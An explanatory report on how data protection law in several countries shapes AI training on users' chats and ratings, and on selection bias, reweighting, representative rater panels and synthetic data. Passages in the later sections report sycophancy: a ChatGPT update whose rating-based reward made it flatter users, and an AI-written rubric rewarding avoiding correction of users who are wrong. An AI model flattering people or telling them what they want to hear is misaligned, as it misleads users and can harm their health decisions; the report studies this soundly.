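The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law, and most of its data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026. The Act lists "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which a company can skip the balancing test. The list does not mention AI. A lab might rely on it to review a conversation about an overdose, but probably could not rely on it to train a model on that conversation.

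The ICO also has to write a statutory code of practice on AI, which courts will have to take into account. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027 (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). In a letter on economic growth, the ICO (2026) wrote that it should make the UK "the destination of choice" for developers who want to test ideas before entering the European market.

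Meta had already used the UK in roughly that way. In mid-2024 it paused its plans to train on public posts in the UK and the EU. Lewis Silkin reports that on 13 September the ICO said Meta needed effective safeguards and a simple way for users to object, and that the ICO would monitor the company but not give "regulatory approval". Meta planned to begin training in the UK within weeks. That month Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion, which arrived in December, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. Meta did not start training in the EU until 27 May 2025.

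The ICO could decide alone, whereas the DPC wanted a position that every EU authority would share. The UK's reforms cannot have caused the gap of about eight months, because Parliament had not yet passed them.

### Brazil

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI. According to Campos Thomaz (2024), the order covered all Meta's products, protected people who did not use them, and set a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day of non-compliance. The suspension did Meta more harm than the fine, which was trivial for a company of its size.

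The ANPD doubted that Meta's legal basis was valid, partly because the posts would include sensitive data, and found "excessive and unjustified obstacles" to opting out. According to Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*, it also objected that Meta had promised to exclude minors' data from training in Europe but had made no adequate announcement about minors in Brazil. It is hard for a company to defend giving people less protection in one region when it has shown that it can provide more in another.

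The ANPD upheld the suspension on first review, then lifted it on 30 August after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify every Facebook and Instagram user, explain the training more precisely, make opting out easier, and stop training on minors' accounts. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024) lists legitimate interest as a valid basis for AI training among the issues the plan addressed. The terms resemble those Meta later offered in the EU, but Brazil reached them in two months because the ANPD stopped the training before negotiating.

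### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) issued guidelines on generative AI in August 2025. Under the guidelines, developers can rely on legitimate interest to train on public data, but should leave out content marked as off limits to scraping. According to Baker McKenzie, a company can train on its users' data if it stays within the purpose for which it collected the data, can show that training is reasonably related to that purpose, or pseudonymises the data. The guidelines are not binding, but companies that follow them will be in a better position if the PIPC investigates.

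On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly went further and passed an amendment that lets companies reuse lawfully collected data for AI development with the PIPC's prior approval. It takes effect six months after promulgation, so companies cannot use it yet. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) sets out three conditions. The AI must be difficult to develop with anonymised or pseudonymised data. The company must have adequate safeguards. The project must serve the public interest, protect people's interests or bring social benefit, while posing a manifestly low risk to the people concerned.

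The amendment could suit safety data better than anything in EU law. It covers improvements to existing models, and BKL suggests "improved service safety" as a public value that companies could cite. The PIPC can also decide that the usual restrictions on sensitive data do not apply to an approved project. The lab could ask to train a classifier on Korean users' conversations about self-harm, explain why rewritten ones work less well, and get an answer before starting. It is unclear whether such a project would count as manifestly low-risk. The PIPC will publish the applicant's name and a summary of any risk assessment, so users would find out about the project.

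An approval covers only the reuse of data the lab already holds, so it would not allow the lab to scrape a forum. The PIPC must halt the processing if the lab breaks a condition or fails, without good reason, to start within six months. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea* reports that the maximum penalty under Korea's general data protection law rose in September 2026 from 3% to 10% of revenue for certain serious cases.

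### Canada

Canada's federal regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published a joint investigation of OpenAI on 6 May 2026. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT. The investigation is unusually relevant to alignment because it examined users' chats and ratings as well as scraped text.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI's collection of scraped and licensed text was too broad, because it included health conditions, political views and information about children without adequate filtering. The regulators found its use of chats proportionate, because OpenAI selected a subset, separated the chats from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details. In the EU, the Cologne court allowed Meta's training largely because the posts were already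 public. The Canadian regulators gave more weight to how much data OpenAI took and how well it filtered the data.

OpenAI still needed consent for both. It argued that people had given implied consent, but the federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators held that it needed express consent, because the data could be sensitive and, when ChatGPT launched, few people expected their data to be used for training. Canadian law has an exception for "publicly available" information, but defines the term too narrowly to cover everything on the open web. Quebec's regulator added that the setting for training on chats should have been off by default.

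The four authorities reached different conclusions about what should happen next:

- **Federal:** resolved, on condition that OpenAI keeps its commitments. It had retired both models and introduced a filter that masks names, phone numbers and similar details.
- **British Columbia and Alberta:** unresolved. OpenAI built its models on scraped data for which it "cannot obtain" consent under their laws.
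- **Quebec:** unresolved on consent and retention, and conditionally resolved on most other issues.

OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings. The federal regulator can only make recommendations, while the provincial regulators can issue orders, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). None of the regulators ordered OpenAI to delete a model.

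The federal regulator noted that people now know more about AI training, so their reasonable expectations have changed. This reasoning favours companies that came later. The Cologne court rightly refused to let the industry's habits shape what users should expect, since otherwise a company could make a practice acceptable by continuing it until it was widely known.

### How the rules compare

| | Does the law cover public data? | What ground does training need? | Can people opt out? | What can a regulator order? |
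|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly not in California | None in general, but companies must keep their promises | No general right to refuse training; Californians can stop sales of their data | The FTC has obtained deletion of data and models |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Legitimate interest for scraped text | Right to object | A halt to processing; fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
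| Brazil | Yes | Legitimate interest, with safeguards | Yes, and the ANPD made Meta simplify it | Immediate suspension, with daily fines |
| South Korea | Yes | Legitimate interest for public data; several routes for users' data; prior approval once the amendment is in force | People can ask a company to suspend processing | Fines; a halt to approved projects that break the conditions |
| Canada | Yes, with a narrow exception | Consent, usually express | People can withdraw consent; Quebec expects training to be off by default | Recommendations federally, binding orders in the three provinces |

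### One rule for everyone, regional rules, or a missing region

The simplest policy is to apply the strictest rule to everyone. For chats, that would mean asking every user for express consent, with training off by default. The request would have to be specific, because a general privacy notice would not be enough for consent under Singapore's draft guidelines of June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore consults on personal data rules for generative AI*.

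Applying the strictest rule worldwide leaves a lab with less data. If the lab asks for consent and 30% of users agree, it needs 200,000 suitable chats to obtain 60,000, compared with about 62,000 if it trains by default and 3% opt out. For scraped text, the strictest rule is close to a ban, because British Columbia and Alberta require consent that a scraper cannot get. A lab that applied it worldwide would lose all 80,000 forum exchanges.

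OpenAI applies some of its privacy protections worldwide. Its filter for personal details covers the training data for all its current ChatGPT models, whichever country the data come from, and its *Korea privacy policy* offers a training opt-out to users everywhere. But its commitments to Canadian regulators did not include turning training off by default, even in Quebec.

The second choice is to handle each region's data under its own rules. Companies routinely do this with notices and contracts. OpenAI has a separate policy for Europe and an addendum for South Korea. It names an Irish company as controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and an American one for everyone else. Meta began training on posts at different times in different places.

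Sorting the data is harder than writing separate notices. The lab must know where each person lives, which means keeping location data it might otherwise delete, and a forum username seldom reveals a country. One chat can also fall under several laws. If a woman in Texas describes the diagnosis of her mother in Toronto, the lab can't assume that American law alone determines how it may use that information.

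Regional datasets don't necessarily require regional models. These laws protect the people in the data, so a lab can filter each region's items under the relevant rules and then train one model on everything that remains. Separate models are useful when the lab wants to be able to withdraw one without affecting the others, but training five assistants for three weeks each would take fifteen weeks of computing. The separate models would also be worse, because each would be trained on less data. Suppose 4% of the 40,000 ratings come from Canada. If errors are proportional to *n*^(−0.3), as in the earlier classifier example, a reward model trained on those 1,600 ratings alone would make about 2.6 times as many errors as one trained on the full set.

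A company can easily and quickly leave a region's users out of training, but the model then learns nothing from their preferences. Meta did this in the EU during its pause, while it trained on Americans' posts. In Brazil, WhatsApp's second-largest market, Meta went further and withdrew its generative AI tools while it negotiated, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). A company loses much more this way, because it gives up the product as well as the data.

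A dataset that excludes a country's users can still contain data about people who live there. OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not apply to its work before ChatGPT's launch, when it had no Canadian staff or offices. The Canadian regulators replied that OpenAI had already collected data about Canadians and was still using that data. A lab that blocks Canadian accounts but scrapes Canadian forums would face the same objection.

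### Why a pooled model hides regional compliance

Each training example slightly adjusts many of the model's internal numbers, and later examples adjust the same numbers again. As a result, a model trained on pooled data has no separate part that holds what it learned from Canadians. A regulator can try to make the model repeat a Canadian's words, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that the lab trained on them. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could not "untrain" a model on request. The company can block a person's details from appearing in answers and filter them out of future training.

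The proof therefore has to come from records of what went into the training data. The regulators had limited access here too, because OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality. They relied on written submissions, interviews and their own tests of ChatGPT. OpenAI also does only limited searches of its training data when a person asks about their own information. If it can't verify that a passage concerns that person, it tells them only whether their name appears.

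Pooling also spreads the consequences of a mistake. If the lab wrongly trains on 1,600 Canadian ratings and an authority orders it to delete the resulting reward model, users in every country lose the benefit of the other 38,400. The lab can limit that risk by recording each rating's region and legal basis, so that it can quickly retrain without the Canadian ratings.

The choice is easy for chats and ratings. The explicit consent the hypothetical lab planned to get for European health data would also largely satisfy the Canadian regulators, so the lab can use the same request everywhere and accept the smaller dataset. Forum exchanges are harder, because the lab can leave out forums based in Canada and posts that mention living there, but some of the remaining pseudonymous posters will still be Canadian. Under the reasoning of British Columbia and Alberta, the lab would still need their consent.

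## Who is missing from the data, and how to measure and correct it

A lab can handle every consent request and opt-out correctly and still end up with a dataset that misrepresents its users, because the people who remain in the dataset may differ from those who are missing. This error is called selection bias. A model trained on the hypothetical lab's health data learns what the remaining people want from a health assistant, which may not be what the others want.

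People are missing from the data for four reasons. Some never use a chatbot. Some users opt out of having their chats used for training, and many of the rest never rate an answer. Some people posted on websites whose operators block AI crawlers. Data protection law mostly affects opt-outs, so attributing skew in the data to the law requires knowing how much each of the other three reasons contributes.

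### People who do not use chatbots

*Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić et al., 2025) cites a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. None of those people could have contributed a chat or a rating, though their share has probably fallen since.

To find out how these people differ, the researchers surveyed 230 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Of these, 136 rarely or never used chatbots and 94 used them at least a few times a week. Women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and rural residents were 40% less likely than city dwellers. People with doctorates were nearly three times as likely to be regular users as people without a two-year degree. Race, age and income made less difference. The researchers balanced users and non-users in the sample, so these ratios may not hold for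 the whole population.

The two groups also wanted different things. Non-users were over four times as likely as users to rank physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to rank caregiving there. In 23 separate interviews, people described trouble with insurance, online forms and healthcare websites. One was still struggling to find a dentist after almost two years in the area, partly because the booking sites didn't work. A health assistant could help someone like this, but the lab's 60,000 chats will contain few such requests.

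Hiring raters online does little to add the missing non-users. When Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 Americans on Prolific in September 2025, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. Comparing that figure with the 66% who have not used ChatGPT slightly exaggerates the difference, because someone who has used only Google's Gemini has used a chatbot but not ChatGPT.

Chat histories that users donate to researchers are lopsided too. Of the 300 donors in Karnam and colleagues' study, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) gathered histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 65.9% of them men. These figures reflect who signs up to crowdwork platforms as well as who uses chatbots.

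Heavy users also distort the data, because dataset builders usually count conversations rather than people. Karnam and colleagues found that only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of them averaged 418 conversations each. If the other 537 were similar, 0.03% of the users produced about 7% of the conversations. A lab can avoid this distortion quite easily by drawing users at random, then taking one or two conversations from each.

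### People who keep their chats out of training

No AI lab appears to have published opt-out rates by age, sex, country or any other group. Claims about who opts out therefore rely on indirect evidence, mostly from studies that asked people to volunteer their data.

The closest evidence comes from Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, paid 1,131 American users $4 each to complete a survey and offered another $20 for their chat histories. Only 237 (21%) accepted. Those who shared their histories had to install a browser extension, but they could choose which conversations to share and could redact sensitive parts.

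Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with non-donors. The estimates below hold the other traits constant.

| Trait | Odds of donating |
|---|---|
| Being single | 49% higher |
| One point more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots | 46% higher |
| One point higher well-being | 17% lower |
| One point more intensive chatbot use | 43% lower |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row. One sentence describes donors as more intensive users, but the regression table gives a coefficient of −0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.75 to −0.38, and its caption agrees. The table is more reliable. The most attached users were the least willing to share, while people who felt worse were more willing. This counts against the common assumption that vulnerable people withdraw first, although accepting $20 from a university is a different decision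 from leaving a company's training setting on.

The absence of some people from the data may also have changed one of the study's findings. Across the whole survey, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27). In the analysis based on donated chats, the association disappeared (−0.08, not significantly different from zero). The second analysis also measured companionship differently, so selection may not fully explain the difference.

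Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for selection with a Heckman model, which estimates what makes people donate and then adjusts the main result. The method works best when some factor affects donation but not the outcome. In this study, every trait in the donation equation (time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status) was also in the outcome equation. The correction therefore relies heavily on an assumption about how unmeasured causes are distributed. The donation equation also omits intensity and self-disclosure, though both strongly predicted donation. A lab would face a similar difficulty, since it may know a user's country and subscription but seldom knows why she opted out.

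Medical researchers have studied this problem for far longer. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their records. About 67% of the 161,604 patients agreed. Those who agreed differed from those who did not, but the size and direction of the difference varied from study to study.

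The bias can be very large. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu et al., 2004) found that 6.9% of enrolled stroke patients died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. Many of the sickest patients died or left before a nurse could ask them, or were too ill to answer. A lab that asks users in crisis for explicit consent risks the same bias, because it will hear mainly from people who recovered well enough to reply.

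Publishing opt-out rates is feasible. England's National Health Service publishes how many patients have opted out of sharing their records for research and planning, broken down by age, sex and area. About one patient in twenty has opted out. More than a million did so in June 2021 alone, after publicity about a plan to collect family doctors' records. If a lab measures its opt-out rate only once, when there is little publicity, its figure could therefore be badly wrong a year later.

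### People who never rate an answer

There is even less evidence about which users press the rating buttons. Karnam and colleagues let their donors include the lists of answers they had rated, but did not examine which users rate most. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) analysed a survey of early ChatGPT users and concluded that ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourage quick comments on performance and discourage discussion among users. Users whose objections don't fit a thumbs-down may not give feedback at all.

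Whether someone rates an answer depends on the answer as well as the person. If 80% of answers satisfy their users, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating compared with 3% of dissatisfied ones, only 57% of the ratings will be positive. A lab that balanced its raters perfectly by age and sex would still get 57%, because the distortion occurs within every group.

OpenAI had a related problem, unconnected to privacy law, in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company withdrew the update and said that a new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would have made the flattery worse.

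### Websites that block crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, is the best-known audit of website restrictions. It examined 14,000 web domains behind three large training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and reconstructed how each site's rules had changed. Within a year, robots.txt files came to rule out at least 5% of the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. These figures date from early 2024 and are too old to use as current estimates.

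*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. By May 2025, 60% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. Developers whose scrapers respect robots.txt, as the EDPB expects, will therefore collect a less reliable selection of news unless they filter for quality or buy licences.

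The effect of missing data on a model depends on the topic. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without data from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. General knowledge barely declined, but leaving out major publishers made the models worse at biomedical research. The study used bulk text rather than alignment data, but a lab that wants to improve health advice has reason to take the biomedical result seriously.

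A block on AI crawlers is often weak evidence about the people who wrote a site's text, and sometimes about the site's operator. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites, so some operators may never have considered whether to block them.

### How uneven opt-outs distort ratings

Opt-outs can change what a model learns. Suppose a lab trains on ratings by default and has two groups of users. Group A makes up 30% of users, and half of them opt out. Group B makes up 70%, and a tenth of them opt out. 80% of group A and 40% of group B prefer a cautious answer to a more reassuring one.

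| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Opt out | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Share of the remaining data | 19.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
| Prefer the cautious answer | 80% | 40% | 52% of all users, 47.7% of the remaining data |

The true figure is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. Out of every 100 users, 15 from group A and 63 from group B remain, and their average is (15 × 80% + 63 × 40%) / 78 = 47.7%.

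An error of 4.3 percentage points is enough here to change which answer scores higher. Under the standard formula for reward models, the cautious answer scores 0.08 points above the reassuring one if 52% of users prefer it, but 0.09 points below if the figure is 47.7%. An assistant trained on the second set of scores would learn to reassure people when most of its users want caution. If 75% of users had preferred caution, the same error would hardly have mattered, because the cautious answer would still have scored higher.

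The general rule is:

error = Cov(*s*, *y*) / mean of *s*

Here *s* is a person's chance of staying in the data, *y* is 1 if the person prefers the cautious answer and 0 otherwise, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is −0.0336 and the mean of *s* is 0.78, which gives a bias of −0.043. The opt-out rate alone is a poor measure of this bias. If opting out is unrelated to what people prefer, the covariance is zero, and a lab could lose half its users without any bias, though it would have less data.

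### What reweighting can repair

The usual remedy is to count under-represented people more heavily. Each remaining member of group A gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and each member of group B a weight of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. The 15 people from group A then count as 30 and the 63 from group B as 70, which restores the correct figure of 52%.

The price is some precision, because the result depends more on fewer people. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

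effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 78 people who remain, the effective sample size is 100² / 137.8 = 72.6, or about 93% of 78. At that ratio, 40,000 ratings from different users would give the lab the precision of about 37,200 equally weighted ones, which is a small loss.

Reweighting works here only because the members of group A who stayed have the same preferences as those who left. Suppose instead that only 60% of those who stayed prefer caution, while group A as a whole still prefers it at 80%. The reweighted figure is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, but the true figure is 52%, so the lab's estimate is six points too low even though it applied the weights correctly. Without weights the estimate would have been 43.8%, so reweighting helps a little, but the assistant still learns the minority's preference.

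For that to happen, everyone who left group A would have to prefer caution, which is extreme. A milder version is quite plausible, because people who are careful with their data may well be careful about their health. The lab could not detect this from the remaining ratings, because it never sees the preferences of the people who left.

The lab can at least calculate the range in which the true figure must lie. In the first example, 37.2 of every 100 users are in the data and prefer caution, and 22 are missing. The true figure is 37.2% if none of the missing users prefer caution, and 59.2% if all of them do. The range is as wide as the share of users missing, so a 3% opt-out rate would make it three points wide. If the lab asks for consent and only 30% agree, the range is 70 points wide. An even split among those who agree would then mean that anywhere from 15% to 85% of all users prefer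 caution.

To narrow the range, the lab has to learn about the users who opted out. It could invite a random sample of them to compare answers to invented health questions, paying them and asking for separate consent. This doesn't require any of their chats. With 600 replies, the lab could estimate the group's preference to within about four percentage points. Because the group is only 22% of users, that uncertainty moves the overall figure by less than one point. Some people will ignore the invitation, and they may be the most cautious, but the lab will still learn far more than it could from weights alone.

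### An experiment with representative panels

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative set of raters changes a model's behaviour. They used PRISM, one of the few public preference datasets that record who the raters are, and drew from it 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people in many countries.

Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery so that it resembles the population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The researchers set targets for American adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that met the targets had 145 raters, who had made 5,737 comparisons. The researchers then trained versions of Meta's Llama model on four sets of data:

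- **Full pool:** all 57,750 comparisons, unweighted.
- **Reweighted pool:** the same comparisons, with each rater weighted by the chance of being drawn for a panel.
- **Panel:** only the comparisons from the 145 raters.
- **PRISM's own US sample:** 9,541 comparisons from 230 raters whom PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

The test used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times.

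| Comparison (8-billion-parameter model) | How often the first model won |
|---|---|
| Reweighted pool against full pool | 52.0% |
| Panel against full pool | 61.8% |
| Panel against PRISM's US sample | 57.6% |

The choice of raters changed the models' behaviour. The order was the same in smaller models with one and three billion parameters, and the advantages grew with model size. But reweighting, the method a lab with uneven opt-outs would most likely use, had a very small effect. Even that effect may not come entirely from the demographic weights, because the reweighted version, unlike the full-pool version, also fixed each rater's total influence regardless of how many comparisons they had made.

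Something besides representativeness probably contributed to the panel's larger advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Representativeness alone should therefore give the two methods similar results on average, but the panel performed much better.

Repetition in training is one possible explanation for the gaps between the models. All the models received the same number of training updates, so each of the panel's comparisons was used about 20 times on average, compared with twice for the full pool. The researchers retrained the panel model with fewer updates, until its parameters had changed about as much as the full-pool model's. The models' ranking did not change and the gaps shrank only modestly, but each comparison was still used about 12 times. The main comparison did not include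 a model trained on 145 raters drawn without regard to demographics, which would have separated the effect of repetition from that of the panel's demographic makeup.

The experiment also drew only one panel, so its confidence intervals don't show how much the results might have differed with another. Only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States, although the panel was meant to represent Americans. An AI judge, not a sample of Americans, decided which answers fitted the principles better. The result is a good reason for labs to run the same test on their own data, but it is weak evidence that reweighting will undo the effects of opt-outs.

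### Demographic data that the law restricts

To reweight by group, a lab has to know who belongs to which group. Five of the seven traits in the PRISM experiment are ordinary personal data, but a lab needs an Article 9 exception to process the other two, ethnicity and religion.

Inferring a user's ethnicity from her name or writing style does not solve the problem, because the inference creates sensitive data about her and may be wrong. The lab can lawfully ask for explicit consent, but people who disclose their religion to an AI company may differ from those who refuse. The lab would then be correcting one selection bias with data that has another.

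The AI Act also permits some providers to use special category data to counter bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission beyond providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to include a lab with a chat assistant. The change entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

The regulation's preamble calls detecting and correcting bias a "substantial public interest", because it protects people from discrimination. That wording connects the new Article 4a of the AI Act to the GDPR's exception for such interests. Besides strict necessity, the article sets several conditions, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises:

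- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- Technical measures must limit reuse, and security must be state of the art.
- The lab must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

The condition about synthetic and anonymised data rules out many uses of real data. The lab can often test whether its assistant gives worse advice to patients from one ethnic group by inventing patients who differ only in their background and comparing the answers. It doesn't need real users' ethnicity unless that test doesn't work. But the lab can't use invented patients to find out which real users have dropped out of the ratings, so it has a better argument for using real data for that purpose.

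It then has to show that the absence of these people from the data causes the kind of bias the preamble describes, which is bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. An assistant that misses warning signs in one ethnic group because few of its members remain in the data fits that description well. The description probably doesn't cover an assistant that is only more talkative than the missing users would like.

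Deletion is difficult in practice because a lab that trains a new reward model every few months would want to recalculate the weights each time. It could keep totals, such as each group's share of the ratings, once nobody can trace them to individuals. But it can't permanently store users' ethnicity in case another bias appears.

Article 4a also leaves most of the GDPR in place. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes only two exceptions, Articles 4a and 59, to the rule that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The lab still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and must inform users and deal with their objections. Article 4a also does not permit the lab to train on the conversations of people who opted out.

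According to Mondaq, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion in January 2026 that supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply but listed this use of sensitive data among their key concerns. Their concern is reasonable because a company needs to know people's ethnicity to prove that it treats ethnic groups equally, and a leak of that information could expose those people to discrimination.

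For most purposes, the hypothetical lab should start with data it can collect without relying on Article 4a. It can count consent and opt-out rates by country, language, age band and subscription, and publish the totals for any group large enough that no individual can be identified. If the rates hardly vary, the lab has less reason to ask users about sensitive traits such as religion. If users in one region refuse twice as often as elsewhere, the lab can send its first follow-up survey there.

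### Privacy limits compared with other causes of skew

CIPL warns that refusals could make models less fair. This is a good argument against privacy rules only if the gaps that refusals leave in the data are large compared with those that would exist anyway.

Ordinary opt-outs probably create smaller gaps in the data than differences in who uses chatbots. Zhou and colleagues found that women were 30% less likely than men to be regular chatbot users. If that holds generally and 5% of male users opt out, about a third of female users would have to opt out to produce an equally large gap. No published evidence suggests a difference of that size. Abolishing the right to opt out would also let the lab recover chats only from people who already use its assistant.

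Consent requests, however, could create a gap as large as the one in chatbot use. That would happen if 30% of men and 21% of women agreed to share their health chats, and a nine-point difference is easy to imagine. The two gaps would multiply, so in a population with equal numbers of men and women, women would contribute 0.49 health chats (0.7 × 0.7) for every one from men, or about a third of the total. CIPL's warning therefore applies much more strongly to the health dataset, where the law makes explicit consent the most practical exception, than to general chats.

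Some privacy measures create gaps that opt-out rates don't show. The lab plans to leave out letters and messages that users paste in, and to remove details about other people. This may remove most of a conversation with a woman who manages her mother's medication, her son's asthma and the clinic's letters, but nothing from a conversation with a man asking about his own knee. Carers could therefore be almost absent from the dataset even if they agree to training as often as everyone else. The lab can check for this by comparing how many items its filters remove from conversations about caring for someone with how many they remove from conversations about the user's own health.

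Deliberately excluding children's data from training leaves no records from children in the dataset, so weighting cannot correct the gap.

Commercial decisions cause other gaps. Business customers' chats usually stay out of training, so a nurse's chats are less likely to be used if she talks to an assistant through her hospital's account than through a personal one. Publishers block crawlers largely to protect their content or charge for it. A lab that recruits its raters on one English-language platform excludes most of the world's people, regardless of data protection law.

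The privacy gaps still matter because they can overlap with the others. An older woman in a rural area is less likely to use a chatbot, may be less likely to share a health conversation with a company, and has more to lose from bad medical advice than a healthy student. If ten such users remain in a dataset of 40,000 ratings, the lab could give each a weight of 100, but then ten people's views would count as a thousand people's. It would be better to cap the weights at perhaps five and spend the money on finding a few hundred more people like them.

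## Replacing real personal data with paid raters, synthetic data and privacy techniques

A lab can avoid many consent requests, objections and gaps in its data by using fewer real conversations. It can pay people to write and rate examples, have a model generate them, remove identifying details, or add random noise during training so that little about any one person can be learned from the finished model. These substitutes matter legally because legitimate interest covers only data the lab needs. They also add expense or reduce realism or accuracy, and a lab has to measure these drawbacks before it can say whether it needs real chats.

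### Paid raters and volunteers

Paid raters are legally the simplest source. The lab or its vendor knows who they are, can explain the project before they start, and can tell them to invent their examples. A few hundred raters can produce 40,000 comparisons, so the lab has a few hundred people to inform instead of tens of thousands of users and everyone those users wrote about. This is seldom too expensive. At €20 an hour and 12 careful comparisons an hour, 40,000 comparisons cost about €67,000, plus recruitment and checking.

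The drawback of using paid raters is that their requests are artificial. A rater might pose as a woman worried about her mother's dizziness, but she doesn't have that problem and loses nothing if the answer is wrong. Volunteers who ask their own questions on a public test site have real problems, but they also submit real personal data.

Three public datasets show how much the setting can matter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was, then checked which answers people had preferred. Each figure below is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

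| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | Real users of an open comparison site | Annotators in five countries, for a dataset about diverse values |
| All graded comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| User makes a wrong moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
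| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Crowdworkers and real users looked similar overall, but as the stakes rose, real users' preference for agreement doubled while crowdworkers' nearly disappeared. A plausible explanation is that people defending their own conduct in a quarrel want support, while crowdworkers playing that part can judge the quarrel from outside.

The comparison can't prove that, because the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and pairs of answers. The researchers, who worked at Meta, examined people's choices without training models on them. Still, the result undermines the assumption that more realistic data are always better for alignment. A frightened user may give a thumbs-up to false reassurance. To learn which answers are medically sound, the hypothetical lab may do better to have clinicians choose between answers to invented questions than to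 rely on its users' ratings. It still needs data from users to find out whether people understand the advice and act on it.

### Synthetic conversations and AI feedback

To make synthetic conversations, a lab typically gives a model a list of topics and invented people, asks it to write what each person would say, and has a model reply for several turns. Filters remove duplicates, and experts check a sample. The lab can generate conversations that its real data lack, such as 500 with people caring for elderly parents.

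Synthetic data may not quite match what the lab asked for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 test messages from invented personas, each meant to pressure the model with a particular tactic, such as flattery or hostility. They then had two other models examine 210 of the messages without telling them the intended tactic. Both models detected that tactic in 76% of the messages, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23%. A lab that asks for veiled hints of suicidal thoughts could likewise get messages that are merely sad, so someone has to read them.

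AI feedback replaces the human rater rather than the user. A judge model scores several answers to a request using a rubric that describes a good answer, and those scores are used to train the assistant. The rubric can introduce unintended errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable values, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

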